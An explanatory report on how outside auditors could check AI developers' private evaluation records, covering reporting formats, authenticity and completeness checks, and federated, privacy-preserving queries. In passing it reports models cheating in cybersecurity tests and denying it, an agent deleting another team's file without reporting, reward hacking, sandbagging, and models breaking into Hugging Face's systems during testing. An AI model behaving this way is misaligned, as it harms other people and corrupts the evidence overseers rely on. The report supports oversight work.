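# Third-party auditor access to AI evaluation results that competing developers keep private

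## What developers keep private about their evaluations, and what an auditor has to establish

Third-party access to AI evaluation results means letting an outside person or body examine the evidence behind a developer's test results while that evidence stays hidden from the public and rival companies. The developers covered here train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All of them run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do (write a working cyberattack, help a novice handle a dangerous virus) or how it tends to behave (cheat, lie, ignore a restriction). They publish some of the results in a model report, often called a "system card", and keep the rest private.

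Most public data on model safety come from developers' in-house testing, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. An auditor is an outside person or body that checks a developer's claims against evidence and reports a finding. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors cannot check these claims from public material. The proposal has more than forty contributors from evaluation groups, universities and think tanks. Published reports rarely give exact test conditions, and a reader cannot tell from them whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding.

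### One evaluation, from test items to decision

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to decide how much of a hacking risk its new model, GPT-6 Astra, posed. Under the company's internal rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a high-level goal. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must strengthen its safeguards during development and before release.

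OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a series of tests of the model's ability to attack software. Staff first ran Astra on ExploitBench, a fixed set of tasks in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks, and it scored 100%. A perfect score can come from skill or from contamination, which is the presence of test material in the training data, so OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, by a wide margin on that set too, and found and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in the process. These results came from a special-access configuration for security work, not the ordinary product. Choosing that configuration is part of elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training.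 Security experts then led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and Astra built complete attacks on both. OpenAI rated the model Critical, having already delayed parts of its development and release.

Every run in such a test leaves a transcript, the full log of what the model received, wrote and did. A grader (a program, a person or another model) uses the transcript to mark the run as a pass or a failure, and can get it wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that every model it examined tried to cheat in at least some runs of its cybersecurity evaluations, by taking an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. The rate was 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Models often failed to admit the cheating when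 testers asked about it. A grader that checks only whether the model reached the goal will count those runs as successes, so someone has to read the transcripts.

The whole body of material behind a score is the evaluation record. Model reports usually carry a thin slice of it.

| Part of the record | What usually reaches the public report | What usually stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Name and topic of the test, sometimes the number of items | The items themselves, where the developer wrote them or they are dangerous |
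| Model version | Name of the released model | Scores of earlier and intermediate versions |
| Settings and elicitation | A line on safeguards or special access | Full prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing budget |
| Transcripts | A few chosen excerpts | The complete set |
| Grading | A sentence on the metric | Grader code and instructions, disputed cases |
| Score | A table or chart, sometimes with error bars | Item-by-item results, abandoned and repeated runs |
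| Date | Publication date and later corrections | When each run took place |
| Decision | A risk rating and short reasons | Drafts, internal objections |

Developers differ in what they disclose about their evaluations. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures. Its entry for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 records that the final rounds of safety tests ran on the version the company released, and that Anthropic ran no tests for chemical risk. No common rule requires developers to disclose either fact. Evaluators complained in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the field has no standard for what a report should include. Public accounts of developers' decisions are especially short. In the report on its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from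 misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and the summary explained the change in one sentence, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents.

### Why the records stay inside, and who might see them

Developers have real reasons for secrecy. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets them out for models that companies use in-house. Figures on computing power can expose research strategy, and a competitor might learn of a new training run well before release. A description of how staff use a model can give away proprietary workflows, some of which trade-secret law protects, and details of safeguards can help an attacker or a misaligned model get round them. Companies also fear embarrassment, for instance if it came out that a model works for long stretches with little human oversight. Charnock and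 colleagues propose summaries for the public and details for trusted third parties, and Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired penetration testers. Sharing details this way addresses most of the worries about competitors, but Charnock and colleagues concede that it does not remove the fear of embarrassment, because an auditor may well dislike what it finds.

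The trusted third party could be a non-profit evaluator, a commercial firm or a government institute. METR, which studies how far AI systems can act on their own, and SecureBio, which tests biological capabilities, are non-profits. Gray Swan sells security testing, and Accenture, a consulting firm, agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Britain and Kenya, among others, have government institutes. Much of the field has ties to the developers. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Accenture also has a business promoting Anthropic's products, NPR reported. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes many of the twelve member groups of the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' own association, as one ecosystem that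 grew on effective-altruist money, with staff who move between its organisations and industry. Shared funding does not make a finding wrong, and most people with the right skills will have had some contact with the companies. But a developer that opens its records still needs to know where the person reading them worked last year and will work next.

### Access to the model and access to the results

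An auditor can ask for model access, to run its own tests on the model, or for results access, to read the record of tests the developer has already run. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between evaluators who run a model themselves and evaluators who work on outputs that others produced. In a joint exercise of national institutes in 2025, for example, Kenyan staff wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated test data in Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record of them running a model. They count the ability to run and repeat a test as a condition of independence, and they are right that anyone reading another party's logs depends on what that party chose to record. Model access gives the auditor new evidence about the current model, but no evidence of what the developer found in earlier tests or what it knew when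 it made past decisions.

One reason auditors want these results is that developers use many important models on their own research, code and training data before releasing them. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that staff used Mythos widely in-house during the later stages of its development. An auditor who waits for the public version may test a model that has changed since its in-house use, months after the risks began.

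Time and money also limit how much outside testers can do. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers described getting days instead of weeks with a new model, often through a single connection with a usage cap, shared with other testers. Larger cybersecurity tests were also becoming too expensive to build and run. SecureBio agreed on five business days with Astra before release and got four, according to NPR. A voluntary standard for evaluators puts the usual need at 20 or more. An auditor could not repeat a developer's full programme of tests in four days, but might read a good part of the record in that time.

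Some tests are dangerous to share or repeat. When OpenAI published its account of Astra, it was still reporting the two zero-days to the software's maintainers, so the transcripts contained working attacks on flaws that might still have been unpatched. Repeating a test also risks an accident. In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone directing them to. Each additional laboratory that repeats such a test adds to that risk.

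### The four checks

An auditor who has a developer's evaluation records still has to establish that each result is authentic, correct, complete and comparable with other developers' results. A result can easily pass one of these checks and fail another.

A result is authentic if the stated model produced it in the stated run and nobody has altered the record since. A result can be inauthentic without fraud. One day after publishing its report on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic (2026) removed a quotation it had credited to that model, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had written it.

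A result is correct if the score follows from the transcripts and the test ran under the settings the developer describes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3 with scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. On September 22 the company revised them because it had misconfigured the evaluation. The original scores could have been authentic but still incorrect, because the fault was in the set-up, which a reader of the card could not see.

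Completeness means that nothing relevant is missing, such as an unfavourable run, a model version or a whole category of test. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the accompanying report did not mention any safety evaluations. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, thought the company had probably not run any but might have done so without disclosing it. Outsiders could not find out which. Selective reporting is a subtler failure of completeness, because each published result may be authentic and correct.

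Results are comparable when they measure the same thing in the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs on Gray Swan's test of AI agents, but its cheating probability was 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Both figures may be right for their own tasks and definitions of cheating, but if one developer reported the first and a competitor the second, the comparison would be worthless. Scores from a single company can have the same problem. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that readers should not generally compare its scores directly with those in its earlier cards, because graders, datasets and policies change.

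### What outsiders can learn without private access

Anyone with a budget can test released models. Gray Swan, a security company, launched a public record of such tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, on December 1, 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks and holds 78 model reports. The company's researchers write the test items, test new releases on them and publish every result, but they keep the items private so they do not end up in training data.

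*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cheating benchmark with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, the agent has to free space in a storage area that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and then finished without filing a report. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%. iAfrica reported results from a different benchmark, which tests agents against malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

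The main benefit is that results can be compared across models. The cheating test covers 20 models and the test of safeguards against chemical misuse covers 54, and each test uses one tester's items and metric. Developers' own reports don't allow this comparison because each uses its own tests. Gray Swan also knows which released model it queried, so it doesn't have to rely on a developer's word for a score.

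Testers with only public access still cannot examine much of what developers can. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. A tester with only the public product measures the model and its safeguards together and learns little about what the other version can do. Developers can test without such safeguards, as OpenAI did for many of the safety results in the Astra card. Public testing also happens after the release decision and cannot recover the developer's earlier runs, so it cannot show whether the company's own reporting is complete.

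Gray Swan's findings are also based on private records, and the company has ties to the firms it ranks. It serves OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Nothing suggests that these ties changed any results, and an OpenAI model may deserve its place at the top of the cheating table. An outsider would need Gray Swan's test items, transcripts and grading to confirm that ranking.

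## Common formats for reporting evaluation results

Gray Swan can compare models using a common set of tests, but an auditor who reads developers' own records has no such set. A common reporting format lists the facts that every developer records about each result, in the same terms, so that a reader can tell which scores measure the same thing. Some formats are checklists for people who write model reports, and others are file layouts that software can read.

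### Why two scores on one test can differ

Meta's LLaMA 65B model has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The two scores came from different harnesses (the software that puts the questions to the model and scores its answers), and *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to that difference.

Scores also depend on the format of the questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, written by SecureBio, asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. In its April 2025 report on the o3 model, OpenAI used a version with one right answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later published a recommended version in which the model must pick out every correct option. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti,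 2025) points out that o3 scored 44% on that version and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier version had hidden. If a competitor's model matched o3 and the competitor reported its 44% on the recommended version, the model would have looked weaker than o1, which scored 59% on the easier one.

Sometimes reported scores differ only because evaluators calculate them differently. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, equals e^(L/N), where L is the total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Batzner and colleagues show that, for the same L, Llama-2-7B's perplexity is 5.47 if evaluators count N in tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 8.79 if they count it in words.

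The number of attempts allowed per task can change a reported score. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, each with a 40% chance of solving a hacking task on any attempt. One developer allows a single attempt and reports 40%. The other allows five and counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The chance that all five fail is 0.6^5, or about 8%, so the second developer reports 92%.

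An auditor cannot convert a single-attempt score into an any-of-five score without knowing how successes are spread across tasks. For example, one developer might give its model one attempt per task and report 40%, while another counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If the second model also has a single-attempt success rate of 40% and its attempts are independent, its reported score could fall anywhere between 40% and 92%. It would be 92% if the model had a 40% chance on every task, and 40% if it always solved four tasks in ten and never solved the other six. If the second developer's evaluation record includes the outcome of every attempt on every task, the auditor can calculate its single-attempt score and compare that with the first developer's 40%. The auditor cannot calculate an any-of-five score for the first developer, which made only one attempt per task.

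Whether to report success per attempt or over repeated attempts can depend on how quickly someone can tell that an attempt has failed. An attacker who sees the result at once can keep trying, and at a 40% success rate per attempt will need 2.5 attempts on average. If each attempt costs $100, the expected cost of a success is $250. For this reason, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that reports consider the expected cost of each success as well as the success rate. A novice who follows a laboratory protocol may not learn for weeks that the protocol was wrong, so the single-attempt score may be more informative in that case.

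Computing budgets have a similar effect. In simulated network attacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An auditor cannot correct for such choices with a fixed adjustment, because they affect models differently. Batzner and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 with two harnesses on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of AI agents. Switching harnesses substantially raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's.

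### The fields a shared record needs

Each field in a good format closes off a particular misreading.

| Field | What the developer records | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, its active safeguards, and whether it matches the released model | Presenting the score of an earlier or more restricted model as the product's score |
| Elicitation | Prompts, harness, reasoning setting, further training, time and computing budget | Mistaking a weak effort for a weak model |
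| Attempts | Number per item, and how they combine (average, best, any success) | Setting a 40% beside a 92% for equally capable models |
| Tools | Web search, code execution, databases | Crediting a model with an answer it looked up, or underrating one that lacked a necessary tool |
| Items excluded | Size of the full test, items actually run, reasons for dropping any | Raising a score by leaving out items the model fails |
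| Grader | Person, program or model; instructions; agreement with human experts | Mistaking lenient grading for ability |
| Uncertainty | Confidence interval and number of runs | Ranking models on differences due to chance |
| Human baseline | Who took the test, how many, their scores, any differences in the test they took | Vague claims that a model is "above expert level" |

The grader field is especially useful for comparing competitors. Developers often use a language model to mark open-ended answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that such graders recognise models from their own family and score them more generously. A company that marks its new model with one of its older models may therefore unintentionally give itself a small advantage.

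Evaluators can exclude runs as well as questions. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 had a "time horizon" of about 13 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which the model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Two developers with different rules about reward hacking could therefore report figures that differ by a factor of two.

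*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, gives a simple example of uncertainty in test scores. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, the range in which its score would probably fall on other questions of the same kind. A competitor's score of 87 therefore gives little reason to think that it is the better model.

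Human baselines are easy to get wrong. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's chemical and biological scores only with those of older Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They acknowledge that even their comparison mixed formats, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

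### What the existing standards require

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues propose, is the most detailed standard for developers' own reports. It covers only tests that use fixed sets of questions or tasks to measure chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: relevance to a threat, construction and grading of the test, elicitation, model performance, baseline performance, and interpretation. Each criterion has a minimum version, worth half a point, and a fuller version, worth one point. To meet the minimum on elicitation, for example, a developer must describe the prompts, the tools and the sampling method, such as keeping the best of several answers. For full credit, it must add details such as the limits on time and tokens.

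An invented example in the standard shows why that detail matters. It gives three accurate scores for one model on the same test. The model averages 47.3% over five runs. With additional scaffolding, the software that helps a model work through a task, it averages 52.6%. With the same scaffolding, larger resource limits and the best of five attempts, it scores 63.7%.

STREAM also lets a developer leave dangerous or proprietary details out of the public report without losing credit if it shows them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party provides a statement for the report. Elicitation details are an obvious candidate for omission because they can help attackers and have commercial value. McCaslin and colleagues say the standard rates only the reporting. A report on a badly flawed evaluation can meet every criterion if it contains enough information for a reader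 to discover the flaws.

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators recommends designing each test around the claim it is meant to support. To measure the most a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest harness and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. To compare models, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget and use a shared harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest credible attack. A report should state the claim it tests, what the tasks involve, the exact system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks, which cover reward hacking, refusals, contamination, broken tasks and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance by the model).

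OpenAI's advice is sound, though the company has a stake in how its models are evaluated. It asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its own agent software, because testing with a simpler harness can underestimate what they can do. It also makes its list of details to report subject to security and confidentiality concerns, the same concerns an auditor has to overcome to see private records.

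Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the UK, the US, Japan, Kenya and the EU, wrote its *Best Practice* document. They completed it around a meeting in Seoul in July 2026 (UK AISI, 2026). It is most specific about logs. Evaluators should keep every input and output, the grader's own logs, the model version, the company that served the model, the version of the test code and all settings. They should also label each log as a debugging, development or final run. Without these labels, an auditor cannot tell an abandoned trial from an unfavourable result.

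The institutes' document also says that, for comparability, evaluators should always score outputs in the same way but may give each model different prompts when the aim is to find out the best it can do. They should develop those prompts on one set of items and report results on another, so that they do not tune the prompts to the test. The document covers only automatically graded tests that already exist. It leaves out agentic evaluations, in which a model takes many steps with tools, as well as safeguard testing and work by domain experts. Much of the evidence behind OpenAI's rating of Astra would fall outside it, although the institutes say that many of the practices carry over to agents.

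Under the Canadian guidance from ISED, an evaluator should disclose at least the test's purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations (including statistical uncertainty) and any conflicts of interest. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and independent overseers, and the developer. Evaluators can share jailbreak methods, dangerous question sets and unreleased test items with trusted bodies under controls, while giving the public a general description. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the terms on which outsiders work, such as their access and independence, more than how a developer reports a score.

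Every Eval Ever, a project of a research group called the EvalEval Coalition, is a schema, or fixed layout, for data files that programs can read. Each file describes one run: who ran it and whether they were the developer, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and the results, including whether a high score is good or bad. An optional second file holds each prompt, output and score, and can include an agent's full sequence of tool calls. Conversion programs turn the logs of common harnesses into this layout, including those of Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source tool. The project has mainly gathered public results, more than 200,000 of them by May 2026, but a company could use the same layout for private records without publishing them. An auditor could then use the same analysis programs at every developer.

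### How developers' reports measure up

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts judged most of the tests separately. All three researchers then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met on its best-reported test |
|---|---|
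| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals on the virology test but no human scores, and the other two companies gave human scores without confidence intervals. Of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues tallied, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met. None of the three reports met the other seven, which included an example question from the test, full details of elicitation and a statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion.

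The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, and all three researchers had helped write the standard they were applying. The sample is also small, and old for such a fast-moving field. Still, the findings suggest that each company could improve by copying the others.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger audit, found worse reporting. It examined about 102,000 public results covering 5,816 models, drawn largely from Every Eval Ever. Of 50,461 combinations of model, test and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the few settings needed to rerun the test. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was missing from 93.9%. For agentic tests, the evaluation's plan and limits were missing in every case.

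For the 180 model-test pairs that both the developer and an outside party had reported, outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic fields on average and developers filled in 0.0%. Some of the blanks may come from the collection process, because software gathered many of the results from leaderboards and converted them. A company may therefore have disclosed a setting even where the field is empty. But an auditor who relied on the same public sources would face the same blanks.

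Reuel and colleagues also compared scores from different organisations for the same model and metric. In 94 of 181 such groups (52%), the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Chance probably explains some of these gaps, because the threshold does not account for sampling error, which can be large on a 100-question test, as in the Canadian example. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a score, so outside checks are rare.

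### Rigid forms and varied tests

A report template designed for multiple-choice questions works poorly for a hacking exercise that lasts for days and has one target. Members of the institutes' network met industry representatives in San Diego in 2025 to discuss such problems. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agreed that templates help others replicate results, but the meeting reached no consensus on how flexible templates should be. ISED warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation. For instance, a company might choose tests that fit the template over tests that reveal more.

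These formats are designed to be flexible. STREAM has separate questions for human and automated graders, and a developer that used no human baseline can explain why one would not be suitable. Every Eval Ever accepts incomplete records and has a place for unusual details. Reuel and colleagues make every field optional because earlier forms that evaluators had to fill in by hand attracted few users. Their system shows what information is missing but gives no grades or pass marks.

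This flexibility leaves gaps in the record. For the median test in their collection, the available documentation covers 10.7% of the fields. Optional fields help build a large public archive, but an auditor comparing competitors needs certain fields filled in every time. A better compromise would be a short set of required fields, with optional ones for each type of test. Even unusual evaluations have a model version, a number of attempts, a way of judging success and a list of anything left out, and a developer can write "not applicable" with a reason. Fear of helping attackers or rivals justifies some omissions from a public report, but far fewer when the only reader is an auditor bound to secrecy.

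### What a format leaves unchecked

A common format mainly helps with comparability, one of the four checks on a result. The tests may still differ, but the format lets an auditor see the differences and sometimes adjust for them, as with the number of attempts. Otherwise, the auditor can only decline to compare the results.

Records of individual test items can also expose errors. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 tests on three models and compared their results with the official records of HELM, a public evaluation framework. On one test, the official run and the rerun used entirely different items despite following the same recipe. On another, the official record showed that models in the Pythia family returned empty answers and scored zero, while in the rerun they produced text and scored slightly above zero. An average score would have hidden both problems. The shared format exposed these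 mismatches, but it could not always reveal the cause when details of how a model was served were missing.

A format depends on honest and accurate entries. Anyone can type the wrong model version into a correctly formatted file, so the format cannot show that a result is authentic. Every Eval Ever does not allow changes to accepted records, and maintainers publish corrections separately, but this protects a record only from the day of submission. Honest entries can also be wrong. OpenAI misconfigured its HealthBench test of Astra, and a form that staff filled in by hand might have described the settings they intended rather than the ones they used. A file generated from the run's logs would be a better guide to what happened.

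The largest gap is completeness, because a developer can fill in perfect records for the runs it likes and leave out the others. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for planning and reporting evaluations, adds pre-registration, in which evaluators document their plan before they run the test and later justify any departure from it. Readers can then compare the results with the plan to see whether any are missing. Reuel and colleagues included a field for a link to such a plan, but it was empty for all 635 tests they collected.

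## Federated queries over results that stay with each developer

In a federated query, an auditor sends code to each organization that holds data, and the organization runs the code itself and sends back only the answers it approves. For example, to learn how often models cheat during tests, an auditor could write one program for every developer to run on its own evaluation records. Each developer would return the number of runs checked and the number that involved cheating. The auditor would not read any transcripts, and no developer would see a competitor's data.

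Health insurers in the United States use federated queries to answer drug-safety questions, and two online platforms have tried them with researchers who studied their recommendation algorithms. As far as public accounts show, nobody has yet run a federated query across the evaluation records of several AI developers, but most of the software exists. The design of PySyft, an open-source library built by the non-profit OpenMined, shows how such a query could work.

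### From question to answer

An auditor might ask what share of each developer's cybersecurity test runs last quarter broke the rules of the task. To answer, the parties first need a shared layout for the records, such as the run files of Every Eval Ever, and a shared definition of a flagged run. The definition is harder to agree on, because one developer may flag a run only after a person has read the transcript, while another flags everything its monitoring program marks as suspicious. The parties must also decide whether three attempts at one task count as one run or three, and whether to count debugging runs.

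Each developer then publishes mock data, a file with the same columns as the real records but invented values. PySyft can split the mock and real data between two servers, according to OpenMined's *Datasite Server*. The low-side server holds only mock data, so a developer can safely open it to outsiders. The high-side server holds the real records and can be air-gapped, with no connection to the low-side server or the internet and access only for the developer's staff.

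The auditor writes a program using the mock file. In this case, the program would select runs by date and type of test, then return the number of runs and the number flagged. Testing it on the mock data will show whether it crashes or misreads a column, but not whether the answer will make sense on real records.

Next, someone on the developer's staff reads the code before moving it to the high-side server. In an example from OpenMined's *Syncing API (.sync)*, a researcher submits one program that returns the sum of a column of numbers and another that returns the column itself. The data owner rejects the second as malicious. A real attempt could be subtler, such as a program that hides data in its error messages, so the owner decides separately whether to release a program's logs and its results.

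The developer also checks the output before it leaves the high-side server, because some leaks depend on the data and nobody can spot them by reading the code. A harmless-looking count of runs by model version would reveal an unreleased model if one row carried an unfamiliar name.

A developer can instead put mock and real data on one connected server and let software approve some queries automatically. This is faster, but attackers can target the server. OpenMined's guide lists no risks for the air-gapped version. That may be nearly right for the data owner, but the auditor has to trust people it cannot watch to run the right program on the right file.

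### Combining four developers' answers

Suppose that four developers run the program and get these totals.

| Developer | Runs | Flagged runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| B | 20,000 | 200 | 1% |
| C | 4,000 | 200 | 5% |
| D | 6,000 | 180 | 3% |

The pooled rate is 780 flagged runs out of 40,000, or 1.95%, while the simple mean of the four developers' rates is 2.75%. The pooled rate is lower because it weights developers by their number of runs, and B, whose rate is 1%, has half of all the runs. If B doubled its testing and its rate stayed at 1%, the pooled rate would fall to 1.63% without any model behaving better. An auditor who cares about how developers compare should therefore prefer the mean, which weights each developer equally.

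The auditor does not need to see the four separate totals to add them up. Wagh, Stibler and colleagues (2025), in *Private Map-Secure Reduce*, describe a system in which each data holder splits its number into three random-looking parts and sends each part to a different server. The parts add up to the original number once everyone drops whole multiples of some large fixed value. Wagh and colleagues use 2^64. With 1,000 as the fixed value, the flagged runs might split like this:

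| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Flagged runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 | 903 | 785 | 200 |
| B | 340 | 71 | 789 | 200 |
| C | 618 | 455 | 127 | 200 |
| D | 229 | 836 | 115 | 180 |
| Sum, without the thousands | 699 | 265 | 816 | 780 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the sum. The three sums add up to 1,780, which becomes 780 when the thousand is dropped. Server 1 received 512 from A, but that fits any total from 0 to 999. The secrecy fails if the data on all three servers is combined, so unconnected organisations should run them. Wagh and colleagues used a similar method to average sleep scores from 1,000 machines that stood in for individual users, in about 59 seconds.

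Query answers can reveal a developer's results even when the inputs stay secret. Suppose the auditor publishes the mean rate for all four developers, 2.75%, and later publishes the mean without C, 2.00%. Readers can then calculate C's rate exactly, since 4 × 2.75% − 3 × 2.00% = 5%. Anyone who knows the number of runs can do the same with pooled figures. If 780 of 40,000 runs were flagged with C included and 580 of 36,000 without it, C had 200 flagged runs out of 4,000. This can happen unintentionally, for example if C misses the deadline for the second query.

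Competitors can also learn something from a single answer, because each knows its own rate. A can work out from the published mean that the other three developers average 3%. If A, B and D shared their rates, they could calculate C's.

A common safeguard is to require a minimum number of participants. In this example, the minimum would have to be four to prevent the leak, because a minimum of three would allow both queries. But with a minimum of four, any one developer could block the answer by not participating.

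In the trial by Wagh and colleagues that comes closest to a query across AI developers, six language models answered the questions in MMLU, each on a machine that represented a hypothetical organisation. The servers combined the models' predictions without seeing any single model's. The combination scored 87.5%, against 84.8% for GPT-4o, the best single model. The software required only that at least five models take part, so someone who could compare a six-model answer with a five-model one might learn about the sixth. The published weights cover only three of the models and add up to about 1, which suggests that fewer than five models had much effect on the answer. The trial also combined new predictions on a public test, whereas an auditor would combine private records of past tests.

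### Noise and what it hides

Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding measured random noise to each answer. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one contributor's data. A program M that adds noise to its answers is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, no answer can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with one dataset as with another that differs only in one contributor's data, so anyone who sees the answer learns little about that contributor. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but noisier answers. For a numerical answer, the usual noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and is symmetric. Its standard deviation is √2 × Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one contributor can change the answer.

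A differential privacy guarantee depends heavily on what counts as a contributor. The dissertation *Topics in Privacy, Data Privacy and Differential Privacy* (2025) includes the way to measure the distance between two datasets among the five building blocks of any such guarantee. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that gives marketers statistics about their audiences while protecting each LinkedIn member. In evaluation records, the contributor could be a single run or a whole developer.

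If the noise has to hide only a single run, Δ is 1, because one run can change the number of flagged runs by at most one. With ε = 1, the standard deviation of the noise is about 1.4 runs. That is 0.0035 percentage points out of 40,000 runs, so the pooled rate is still 1.95%. But the auditor can also repeat the query without C and subtract. The noise in the two answers combines to a standard deviation of 2 runs, so the auditor still learns that C had 200 flagged runs out of 4,000, give or take a few, or a rate of about 5%.

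To hide a whole developer, the noise must be large enough to mask the largest change that one developer could make. The auditor might ask how many of the four have rates above 2.5%, and the true answer is two, C and D. One developer can change this count by at most one, so the standard deviation is again about 1.4, but now the true answer can only lie between zero and four. After rounding, the published answer would be wrong about 61% of the time. About one time in seven, the unrounded answer would fall below zero or above four. The mean is no easier to protect. Even if the developers agreed to count any rate over 10% as 10%, one of them could still move the mean by 2.5 points, so the noise would have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which is larger than the true mean of 2.75%.

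Raising ε to 10 would cut the noise on the count to 0.14. But it would also allow some answers to be up to 22,000 times as likely with one version of C's records as with another, which gives C little protection. The noise is a problem because only a handful of companies train frontier models. An error of 1.4 would not matter in a count across 1,000 companies. Differential privacy suits the parts of an evaluation record that concern many people, such as the volunteers in a study of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work.

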